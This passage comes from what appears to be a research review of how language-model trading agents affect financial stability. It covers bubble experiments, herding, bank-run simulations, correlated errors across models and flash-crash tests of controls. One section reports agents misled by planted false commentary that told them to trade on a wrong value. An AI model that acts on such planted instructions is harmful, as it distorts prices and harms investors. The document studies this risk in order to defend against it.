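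Some of the estimates are very imprecise. For live cattle, α is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.22, so value traders might close half of a gap in about a month or take more than a year. The estimate for the American stock index is more precise, at 0.027 with a standard error of 0.007.

That error does not include uncertainty about the model itself. The 2018 version put α for the same index at 0.015, which implies that value traders need 46 months to halve a gap instead of 25. Majewski and colleagues found that the American and Canadian indices each had two favored price levels, one above value and one below. But on the same data, the revised model's tests could not rule out a single favored level for either index, though they did rule one out for the British, Australian and Japanese indices.

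The parameters probably also change over time. Kurth and colleagues note that the best time scale for following trends varied as much over the centuries as it did between assets, but they used a single value throughout. They leave the question of how the other parameters changed to future work. Because gaps can take years to close, a short period contains too few corrections to estimate α well, while a long one may combine several different markets. The Sydney housing model had a similar problem, as its trend parameter changed sign from one period to the next.

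Even the profitability of trend following is hard to track. Kurth and colleagues calculated its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. For stock indices, the ratio was 0.95 in 1890–1950 and 0.66 afterwards. The decline could be real, but returns are noisy. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* estimates that an investor would need about 400 years of data to confirm a Sharpe ratio advantage of 0.1.

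### When buyers run out of money

Both versions of the fitted model assume that a given net order always has the same price impact. Kurth and colleagues consider this reasonable over months but say that the evidence rules it out over a day or less. The model is also not designed for sudden jumps. Majewski and colleagues therefore removed several turbulent periods from the data, including the British stock market crash of 1973–74, so the estimates describe fairly orderly markets.

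A loss of depth could make even these markets unstable. In the revised fit, the American index has α = 0.027 and β = 0.32, and trend followers forget 20% of past price changes each month. The earlier stability condition, β < 1 + α/m, then implies that the market becomes unstable when depth falls by about 82%. For the German index, a fall of about 65% is enough. These figures are illustrations, since monthly estimates are weak evidence of who would trade during an hour-long crash.

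Each day, the simulation in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* searches for the price at which value investors, trend followers and noise traders together want to hold exactly the available shares. It therefore doesn't need a fixed price impact. Each group's demand depends on its wealth, so value investors who have lost money can buy fewer of the shares that others sell.

Volatility was low and nearly constant across most divisions of wealth among the three groups. It jumped when trend followers had a lot of money and value investors had little. In one simulated run of 200 years, the groups' wealth explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The most volatile episodes came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich.

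The effect of one strategy on another also depends on how wealth is divided among them. The three groups earned about the same when noise traders had 43% of the money, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Near that split, additional trend-following money raised value investors' returns, but it lowered their returns when they had 55% of the money. An estimate of this effect from one period could therefore have the wrong sign in another.

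Competition restrained trend followers, but slowly. Near the balanced point, each extra percentage point of total wealth they held reduced their annual return by about 0.19 percentage points. But chance gains and losses were so large that the division of wealth could stay far from balance for more than a century. Losses may eventually eliminate destabilizing traders, as Friedman argued, but too slowly to offer much protection.

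The simulation is a toy market, and its researchers chose the parameters partly for conceptual interest. It can show how value investors' losses make a market fragile. But because it finds a price every day at which all orders match, it can't show what happens when dealers stop quoting prices for ten minutes.

### What a fitted model can forecast

A fitted model predicts the direction of prices only modestly better than chance. Suppose a stock index is 50% above value and has no trend. In the cubic version of the 2018 model, value traders lower the index by 1.35% over the next month, while noise typically moves it by about 4.2% either way. A forecast that the price will fall would be right about 63% of the time. When the price is only 10% above value, the forecast is hardly better than a coin toss.

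Even these odds hold only if the forecaster knows the value. With the proportional version's estimates for the American index, the filter's current estimate of value has a standard error of about 23%, even if every equation is correct. An apparent gap of 25% between price and value could easily be an error. A fitted model, like the unfitted ones, cannot predict when a crash will happen.

Conditional forecasts are more useful for regulators. In the revised fit for the American index, the market would become unstable if trend followers' orders grew to about 3.6 times their present size and nothing else changed. Allowing for one standard error in the trend estimates, the threshold ranges from roughly 2.5 to 6 times.

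That calculation treats AI traders as additional trend followers that behave like the existing ones. But a language model might follow trends only after certain news, or change its behavior in every account when its developer updates it. Past prices contain no information about a rule that nobody has traded on yet, so researchers have to observe the new traders directly.

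## Laboratory markets with people and with language models

Laboratory markets allow this kind of direct observation because the experimenter sets the fundamental value, rather than inferring it from prices, and records every forecast or order. The experimenter can also give people and language models the same instructions and compare them.

### A market made of forecasts

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments*, asked groups of six people to advise imaginary pension funds on a single share. Nobody in this market sends orders. Over 50 periods, each adviser forecasts the share's price, and a higher forecast makes that adviser's fund buy more. The price in period t is

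p(t) = [(average forecast for period t+1) + 3] / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and dividing by 1.05 accounts for the 5% interest that the funds could earn at a bank. The fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. If the six forecasts are 64, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 80, their average is 70 and the price is 73 / 1.05 = 69.5. If all six forecasts are 60, the price is also 60.

A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points. An error of 2 reduces this to 1,194, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing. The advisers know the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate the fundamental value, but they don't know the price equation or one another's forecasts. They can't forecast more than 1,000, a limit they discover only if they try to exceed it.

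The pull toward value is weak, because the price is only about 5% closer to 60 than the average forecast is. The advisers must also forecast two periods past the latest price they have seen. If each of them forecasts that price plus g times the latest price change, the market is identical to the α–β market, with α = 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.05, and β = g/1.05.

If they add the latest change once, β is 0.95 and the swings slowly die out. But the forecast covers two periods, so anyone who extends the trend in a straight line adds the change twice, which makes β about 1.9, far above the limit of 1. With that β, if the last two prices were 60 and 62, the next four would be about 66, 73, 85 and 107.

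Five of the six human markets had a bubble. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) counts a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The highest price averaged about 790 across the six markets. The bubbles took about 16 periods to peak and 3 more to lose half their height, although the fundamental value never changed.

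### Where following the trend pays

People don't follow trends in every market. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*, compared two markets in which people forecast only one period ahead. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, give the price equations:

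Positive feedback: p(t) = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05 + noise

Negative feedback: p(t) = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05 + noise

The first market resembles a share market, where people who expect a high price buy and push it up. The second resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. The fundamental value is 60 in both. An average forecast of 70 produces a price of about 69.5 in the first market and 50.5 in the second.

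In the positive-feedback market, people on average expected the price to move again by 67% of its latest change, and prices often kept fluctuating. In the negative-feedback market the figure was zero, and prices usually settled at 60 within ten periods. The pay rule helps explain the difference, because it gives people in the positive-feedback market little reason to correct a mistake they all share. If all six people forecast 70 in that market, the price lands within 0.5 of their forecast and they earn almost the full reward. In the negative-feedback market, the same forecasts are off by 19.5 and earn nothing.

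A housing market combines the two kinds of feedback, because buyers who expect high prices bid more, which raises prices, and builders who expect them build more, which lowers prices. Bao and Hommes found that new supply dampened bubbles in laboratory housing markets. The α–β market suggests why. Suppose people forecast one period ahead and add 1.2 times the latest price change. With no building, the price ends up 95% as far from value as the average forecast, so β is 1.14 and the swings grow. If building reduces the 95% to 70%, β falls to 0.84, α rises from 0.05 to 0.3, and the swings die out.

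Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the two feedback markets with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. Both models followed trends under positive feedback and mostly ignored them under negative feedback. GPT-4's trend coefficients were close to the human average, while GPT-3.5's were higher. Under positive feedback, prices in the GPT-3.5 markets rose and fell in long, slow swings, while prices in the GPT-4 markets quickly settled slightly above 60. Copies of each model also differed less from one another than people do.

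The researchers examined how one of the GPT-3.5 bubbles ended. After one agent's lower forecast had slowed the rise, another cut its forecast by 2.5, even though it had written that the price would rise further. The researchers attribute this mismatch to randomness in the model's output. As in the α–β market, a slowdown was enough to start the fall. The price stopped rising, the other agents gradually lowered their forecasts, and the price fell for the rest of the experiment.

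### Fifteen language models in the 2008 market

Saxena and colleagues, who include Hommes, used the harder market with two-period forecasts. They tested 15 language models, each in a market of six copies of the same model, with almost the same instructions as the people had received. Each agent was given all past prices, its own forecasts and its last two responses. The table shows the human markets and nine of the models, with the researchers' measures of overpricing converted to prices.

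| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average highest price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
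| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – |

Five models formed bubbles. Seven others, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, did not, but at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at or very near 60.

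Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results in how often bubbles formed and how large they were. But its bubbles peaked in less than half the time and then took almost three times as long to lose half their height.

A bubble can form even when the agents forecast accurately. If everyone expects the gap between price and value to grow by 5% a period, the equation makes that forecast come true, and the price can keep rising. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap grew faster than 5% a period. It did in 95% of Qwen3-14B's bubbles and 80% of the human ones, but only 17% of o3's.

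Qwen3-14B's forecasts were more likely to produce bubbles when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, a feature that can be switched off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the agents to consider accelerating trends, such as exponential growth, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that bubbles come from models of middling ability that extrapolate aggressively. Weaker models don't project an accelerating rise, and stronger ones calculate that the share is worth 60. This explanation fits most of the 15 models but not o3, which formed a bubble in every run even though the researchers class it as at or near the frontier. A bank therefore could not safely assume that a more capable model would be steadier.

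Some models may also have learned about the experiment from their training data. When Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash identified the original paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash described its main finding. The three models whose prices stayed near 60 are all among these five, so familiarity with the published analysis may partly explain their steady prices. It can't be the whole explanation, because o3 recognized the paper and still formed bubbles, and none of the models guessed how high the prices went. The other four models that formed bubbles showed no sign of recognizing the experiment. The bubbles are therefore better evidence than the steady prices of how language models behave in an unfamiliar market.

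### When different models share a market

Every model except Qwen3-32B either always formed bubbles on its own or never did. Mixing models made the outcome much harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues built a market from one copy each of two models that form bubbles on their own, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, and four that do not, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini.

| Outcome | Share of 50 runs |
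|---|---|
| Bubble, with high volatility only in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, with high volatility only in the second half | 12% |
| Bubble, with high volatility in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and little volatility | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs, which had identical agents and instructions and differed only in the randomness of the models' answers. When the researchers reduced that randomness, bubbles formed in 41% of runs at one setting and 55% at another, so the randomness was not the main reason the results varied. In the six runs where the turbulence came late, it would have been hard to predict the later periods from the first 25.

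Two trend followers could not have produced the highest of these prices on their own. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both kept forecasting 60, the price could not have exceeded about 660, even if the other four agents had forecast the limit of 1,000. Prices went well above 660, so at least one of these two models must have changed its forecasts.

To see how they changed, Saxena and colleagues put one of these two models in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend as the price moved away from 60. Brock and Hommes's traders likewise switch rules when another earns more.

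A value forecaster has little reason to hold out against the others. If five agents forecast 100 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 92, only 6 lower than the 98 it would be if all six forecast 100. The sixth agent will earn nothing for its forecast unless the next price is within 7 of 60, which is unlikely while the other five are forecasting a rise.

GPT-5 Mini first averaged the fundamental value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to base its forecast on what it predicted the other agents would forecast. It sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its instructions, so its familiarity with the experiment probably gave it an advantage.

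| Sixth agent, with five copies of Qwen3-14B | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the other five | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A single agent can have this much influence because the other five extrapolate the price it helps to set. Suppose the other five all forecast 200. If the sixth compromises between value and trend and forecasts 130, the price is about 182. If it predicts that the others will raise their forecasts and chooses 220, the price is about 197. The five trend followers project a much faster rise when the price is 197.

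GPT-5 Mini's "dampening" only stretched the bubbles over more periods, since every market with five copies of Qwen3-14B still had a bubble. Gemini-3-Flash's effect on the rise was also small, about half a period, and its effect on the fall was clearer. The difference in earnings is more worrying, because a firm choosing between the two by their results would pick Gemini-3-Flash, which sharpened the bubble and earned more than the trend followers around it. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubble and earned less than they did. De Long and colleagues' speculators also profit by acting ahead of trend followers, but they do so by trading, not by forecasting as these agents do.

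Language models don't always switch so readily. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, had 32 agents trade five American shares at 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts. The researchers told half the agents to favor whichever style had earned more, and independently told half to favor the more popular style. Each instruction had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four models tested, and both effects were barely significant.

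The agents in that experiment could not move prices, so a style did not become more profitable when more of them adopted it. In the Hommes market, a trend forecast becomes more accurate when others make it too. That probably gives a model a much stronger incentive to switch, although the two studies also used different models.

### Auctions with cash and orders

In the Hommes market, a forecaster who is off by 700 earns the same as one who is off by 7. Nobody can lose money, go bankrupt or borrow, so the market can't show whether losses would eventually drive trend followers out or force them to sell.

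Two other studies used auctions in which language models place orders and pay with their own simulated cash. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets of 20 copies of one model for 30 periods. Each agent started with 100 in cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% a period, each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The fundamental value was therefore 14 in every period, which is the expected dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same auction for 20 periods, after three practice rounds.

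The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured by the square root of the average squared gap.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models trade much closer to value than people do. Prices in their 19 human markets were further from value than those of any model in either study. But Ouyang and Sui found bubbles in many of their markets and saw the models as strikingly similar to human investors. The studies disagree partly because Ouyang and Sui ran no human markets for comparison, so they can't say whether their bubbles were large by human standards.

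GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both studies, and their typical gap was about six times as large in Ouyang and Sui's study as in Henning and colleagues'. Ouyang and Sui's instructions stated that the share was worth exactly 14, which should have made accurate pricing easier, so a lack of information does not explain the larger gap. The studies also differed in the number of periods, the practice rounds and the wording of the instructions, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

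The wording of agents' instructions can have a large effect on its own. When Ouyang and Sui told every agent to chase price trends, their reported outcome, apparently the average price, rose from 17.0 to 22.3. It fell to 15.4 when they told every agent to rely less on trends and more on value. An instruction that made agents more afraid of losses lowered it to 14.1, so strengthening a human bias does not always enlarge a bubble.

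The agents' forecasts also followed recent prices, even though the agents had been told that the value was constant. After a 10% price rise, they forecast a return about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current period and about 4.4 points higher over ten periods. Agents who forecast a rise were much more likely to buy. Ouyang and Sui argue that the link between forecasts and trades is tighter than among human investors, who often fail to act on their stated expectations. The forecasts in the Hommes market are therefore somewhat better evidence about trades than human forecasts would be.

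Agents in these auctions can run out of cash, but they still can't borrow or sell short. The buyback also gives them an anchor that the Hommes market lacks. It pays 14 per share at the end, so an agent who buys at 25 and fails to resell loses money unless dividends make up the difference. The Hommes market ends after 50 periods with no buyback, and its advisers earn nothing for being right about value. This difference alone could keep bubbles smaller in the auctions.

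GPT-4 may have looked so steady in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' experiment because the agents forecast only one period ahead. At that horizon, a trend coefficient of 0.67 corresponds to a β of about 0.64, which is well within the stable range. If the same agents had to forecast two periods ahead and added 0.67 of the latest change for each period, β would be about 1.28 and the market would be unstable.

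Auctions that mixed different models again gave less predictable results. Henning and colleagues put four copies each of six models into a single market and ran it three times. Prices stayed near 14 in two runs, and a bubble formed in the other. Ouyang and Sui paired 12 copies of one model with 12 of another. In several pairings, the mispricing fell between the levels the two models produced alone, but in others it was as large as the more bubble-prone model produced alone.

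The results of these forecasting and auction experiments may not hold for newer models, and none of the models tested is among today's leading ones. In Ouyang and Sui's auctions, Llama 3.1 70B had the largest mispricing of all 14 models, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B had almost none. A difference that large within one family means that each new version needs to be tested separately.

### Ignoring the crowd and running from it

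Herding experiments test whether a trader ignores private information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, distinguish herding from momentum trading, which responds only to past prices. They repeated an experiment, based on Avery and Zemsky's model of herding, that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals.

The asset starts at a price of 50. If an event has occurred, the asset's true value is either 0 or 100, and each informed trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The traders act one after another, and a dealer adjusts the price after each trade. In one version, everyone knows that the event has occurred, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the event has only a 15% chance of occurring, and the dealer can't tell whether it has. The price then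 reacts too little to each trade, and following earlier traders can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee (2026) report results for four models in an updated version of the paper.

| Share of decisions | People | Language models | Language models with guidance on maximizing profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event certain: followed own signal | 46% | 61% | – |
| Event certain: herded | 5% | 0% | – |
| Event uncertain: followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
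| Event uncertain: herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of such models could lead to fewer bubbles. But the professionals rarely herded either, so the models had little herding to reduce. Much of the difference came from people who declined to trade on one or both signals.

The models' independence was also partly a mistake. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Given that history, the asset's expected value was 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the history. It valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, and chose to sell when the signal was bad.

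When given guidance on how to maximize profit, the models herded in almost half of their decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. How independently they act therefore depends on their instructions, and a trading firm would have a financial incentive to give them this guidance.

Language models behave very differently when other agents' exits cause them losses. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven leading models in simulated bank runs. In each simulation, 15 agents with deposits at the same bank decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank can survive if they stay, but large withdrawals force it to sell assets at a discount, which leaves less for the remaining depositors. The agents see the bank's financial state from the previous round but not one another's decisions.

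The bank failed in 77% of these simulations. In a similar test, where eight lenders decided whether to renew a borrower's loans, the borrower defaulted in 83%. When the agents instead had to pool money for a project, with refunds if it did not start, only 23% of attempts failed. Agents lose little by waiting in that case, whereas the last depositor to leave a failing bank may lose everything.

None of these agents followed a price trend or needed to imitate the others. As with the loss limits in Morris and Shin's model, each agent's exit gave the others more reason to leave. A language model that ignores the crowd in Hansen and Lee's experiment could therefore still join a bank run, because the bank's condition is itself a good reason to withdraw.

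Less is known about how the same model's behavior changes as a market moves from calm to crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

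## How alike AI traders are and when that causes losses

A market adds up its traders' orders, so one trader's mistake does little harm if another makes the opposite mistake. But copies of a language model often make the same mistake, and their errors cancel out less as the correlation between them rises.

### Why more traders may not help

The formula given earlier for correlated errors comes from adding up the errors of N traders. Each error has a variance of σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, so the variance of the total is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

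[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²

If the traders were independent, the variance would be σ²/N. The effective number of traders, n, therefore solves σ²/n = σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ², which gives

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.5, ten traders are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent traders, and 1,000 traders are equivalent to 1,000/500.5, or about 2.0. The second part of the variance doesn't shrink as N grows, so no group can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent traders.

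| Correlation between errors | 10 traders are worth | 1,000 traders are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Suppose each of 1,000 traders typically buys or sells 100 shares too many, and net purchases of 10,000 shares raise the price by 1%. If the mistakes are independent, they typically add up to about 3,200 shares, which moves the price by about 0.3%. If the correlation between them is ρ = 0.5, they typically add up to about 71,000 shares, which moves the price by about 7%.

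The formula covers only how errors vary. If every trader always overvalues the share by $10, that shared bias adds nothing to the variance, but the average estimate is still $10 too high. The formula also leaves out when traders act and whether they buy or sell after a price rise.

### How alike language models are

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites two measurements of similarity between models. In one, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. For *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on 50 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. With 5 to 40 copies, the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

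The copies could see the market price, so they might have imitated one another. But when models from four families answered alone, copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68. The average for models from different families was 0.40. At that correlation, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, a late training stage that steers a model toward the kinds of answers evaluators prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

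These results come from a test of common misconceptions that involved no share prices or trends. Some of the questions are hard for almost everyone, so a group of people would also make correlated errors. Without a human comparison, the figure of 1.4 doesn't show that language models are more alike than human traders.

The other measurement comes from *AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025), which compared stock-price predictions by eight American, European and Chinese models for technology, car and communications companies. The predictions were positively correlated, but McClellan deliberately did not measure their accuracy. Two forecasters who are always right also make perfectly correlated predictions, so these correlations can't be used for the formula's ρ, which is the correlation between errors.

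Ross and colleagues ran a test closer to trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price momentum, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, then used a regression to remove the part of its orders explained by the gap between price and value. They call the remainder "non-corrective" and measured its correlation within each of the 21 pairs of models.

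The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models, so averaging even a large group of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

Pairs of more capable models were also more correlated. Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' votes in blind comparisons and by a test of knowledge and reasoning. The votes and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs. With test scores in place of votes, the figure was 58%. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. This is compatible with the gap Begin and colleagues found between same-family and mixed pairs, because their same-family pairs were copies of one model, while Ross and colleagues always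 paired two different models.

### How strong the capability result is

Each of the seven models belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. One weak model that trades erratically would produce six low correlations. The reported significance (p = 0.001 or lower) is therefore probably overstated. A better test would shuffle the seven capability scores among the models many times and count how often the shuffled scores produce a relationship at least as close.

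Averaging five answers also raises the measured correlation. Suppose two models have the same underlying tendency, and the randomness in a single answer has the same variance as that tendency. Their single answers would correlate at 0.5, but their five-answer averages would correlate at 0.83. Real orders come from single answers. If more capable models answer more consistently, their measured correlation would be higher even if their tendencies were no more alike.

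The correlation also doesn't show what the models have in common. Suppose two models each buy two shares for every dollar the price is below value and three more for every 1% it has recently risen. The regression removes their response to value, and the remaining "non-corrective" orders are perfectly correlated because both models follow the trend. If both instead sold when volatility was high, those orders would also be correlated, but weakening trend following would not help.

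Other evidence makes a shared response to momentum plausible. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found that language models put too much weight on recent performance, much as people do, although stock returns tend to reverse in the short run. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a model's forecast for the next month rose by 0.39 percentage points for each extra percentage point of return in the latest month. Ross and colleagues could check this by adding momentum to their regression and seeing how much the correlation shrinks.

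### When agreement helps and when it harms

Ross and colleagues replaced noise traders in their simulated markets with copies of one model, which brought the price closer to value. The remaining gap between price and value differed between models because their agents placed orders of different sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite bought about 1.5 shares per dollar of underpricing, and the average gap was $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 bought about 1.15 shares per dollar, and the average gap was $2.10.

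This experiment does not isolate the effect of correlation. The LLM agents saw a fair-value signal and the noise traders did not, so replacing a noise trader with an LLM agent made the market both better informed and more uniform. A cleaner comparison would be to give the same signal to copies of one model in some markets and to different models in others.

False commentary reversed the result. When the share was worth $120, an agent that believed the signal was 25–30% too high would value it at $92–96 and sell at $100. In markets with only LLM agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Every order had moved the price toward value under neutral commentary, but under false commentary only 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

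This failure did not require trend following, because all the agents had read the same false statement. The commentary also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions. The test is harsh, since real traders would usually see contrary opinions too.

Using several models would not remove every cause of similar trading. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their trading limits at similar times whichever model they used. Giving them different starting portfolios would do more to spread out those times than giving them different models.

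A mixture of models can also produce one-sided orders because some models stop trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay put five agents from each of three model families in a market and changed only the wording of an announcement. When the announcement said the company planned to issue new shares and included added interpretation, the orders were as varied as if about 2.6 families had traded equally. With a plain factual version, that number fell to about 1.5 because most of the orders came from Llama agents.

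Yet net selling barely changed, from 29 orders to 26. When the company announced layoffs, the variety of families stayed at about 2.3 under both wordings, but net orders went from 54 sales to 55 purchases. Adding an explanation raised the share of Mistral agents that traded from 14% to 75%, and they only bought. A regulator who counted the installed models would have missed both changes, and one who counted the families that traded would have missed the switch from selling to buying. The market was too deep for the orders to move prices much, so the experiment measures how similar the orders were but not losses.

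### How many agents make a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* estimates how many agents it takes for similar decisions to cause a crash. The paper first measures how three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, trade a holding of 300 shares. After one unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

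The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall in five minutes if its holding was already 3% below the purchase price. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it had already lost money on them.

The researchers put agents with these tendencies into the market for the thinly traded $100 stock described earlier. Each agent made a trading decision every four minutes, at staggered times. They counted a flash crash when the price fell at least 5% below fundamental value. When the report was false, flash crashes were rare with 100 agents and certain with 300.

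| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash after the false report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

A short calculation gives a similar threshold. Value traders in this market buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of underpricing, so agents must sell 400 shares a second to hold the price $5 too low. If each agent sells 300 shares within the same four minutes, that takes 320 agents. Fewer are enough in the simulation, because price impact increases when prices start to swing. When price impact was held constant, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did.

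The threshold therefore depends on how much and how quickly agents sell, as well as how alike they are. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did in 97%. The number of agents needed to cause a crash grew roughly in proportion to market depth.

Mixing the three models did not help after the false report, because all three sold. With 200 agents, the mixed market crashed in 92% of runs, as often as the one with only DeepSeek. Diversity helped more when the models' responses differed. In a separate test, a large sale by other traders lowered the price by 9.2% before it recovered. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and 12.8% with 400 agents divided among the three models, partly because Luna did not sell in response to price changes.

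DeepSeek's selling in that test resembled trend following, since a falling price led it to sell and its sales lowered the price further. But it sold mainly when it had also lost money on its holding, so it was partly acting like a trader with a loss limit. The link to trend following is clearer in another test, where the researchers told one fifth of the agents to act as momentum traders and gave the rest other investing styles. With 400 Luna agents, a sale that normally lowered the price by 2.6% caused a flash crash in every run, though it never caused one under the original instructions.

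Even true news could make the price overshoot. When the share lost 8% of its value, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below its new value. These agents had no estimate of the share's value and sold everything. Ross and colleagues' agents, which had improved prices when their information was accurate, saw such an estimate and matched their orders to the gap between it and the price.

The crash experiment's main weakness is its small number of measured decisions, nine for each combination of price change, headline and position. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller sale caused a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how those decisions were resampled. The false-report result is more reliable because DeepSeek and Gemini always sold. When Luna instead made its decisions live during the simulation, crashes were just as frequent.

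### Which controls prevented the crashes

American rules already require brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. American exchanges also pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. The researchers tested versions of these controls and a rule requiring agents to confirm a report with a second source. The table shows the average deepest fall below value with 400 DeepSeek agents.

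| Control | After the false report | After the smaller sale | After the larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on the agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

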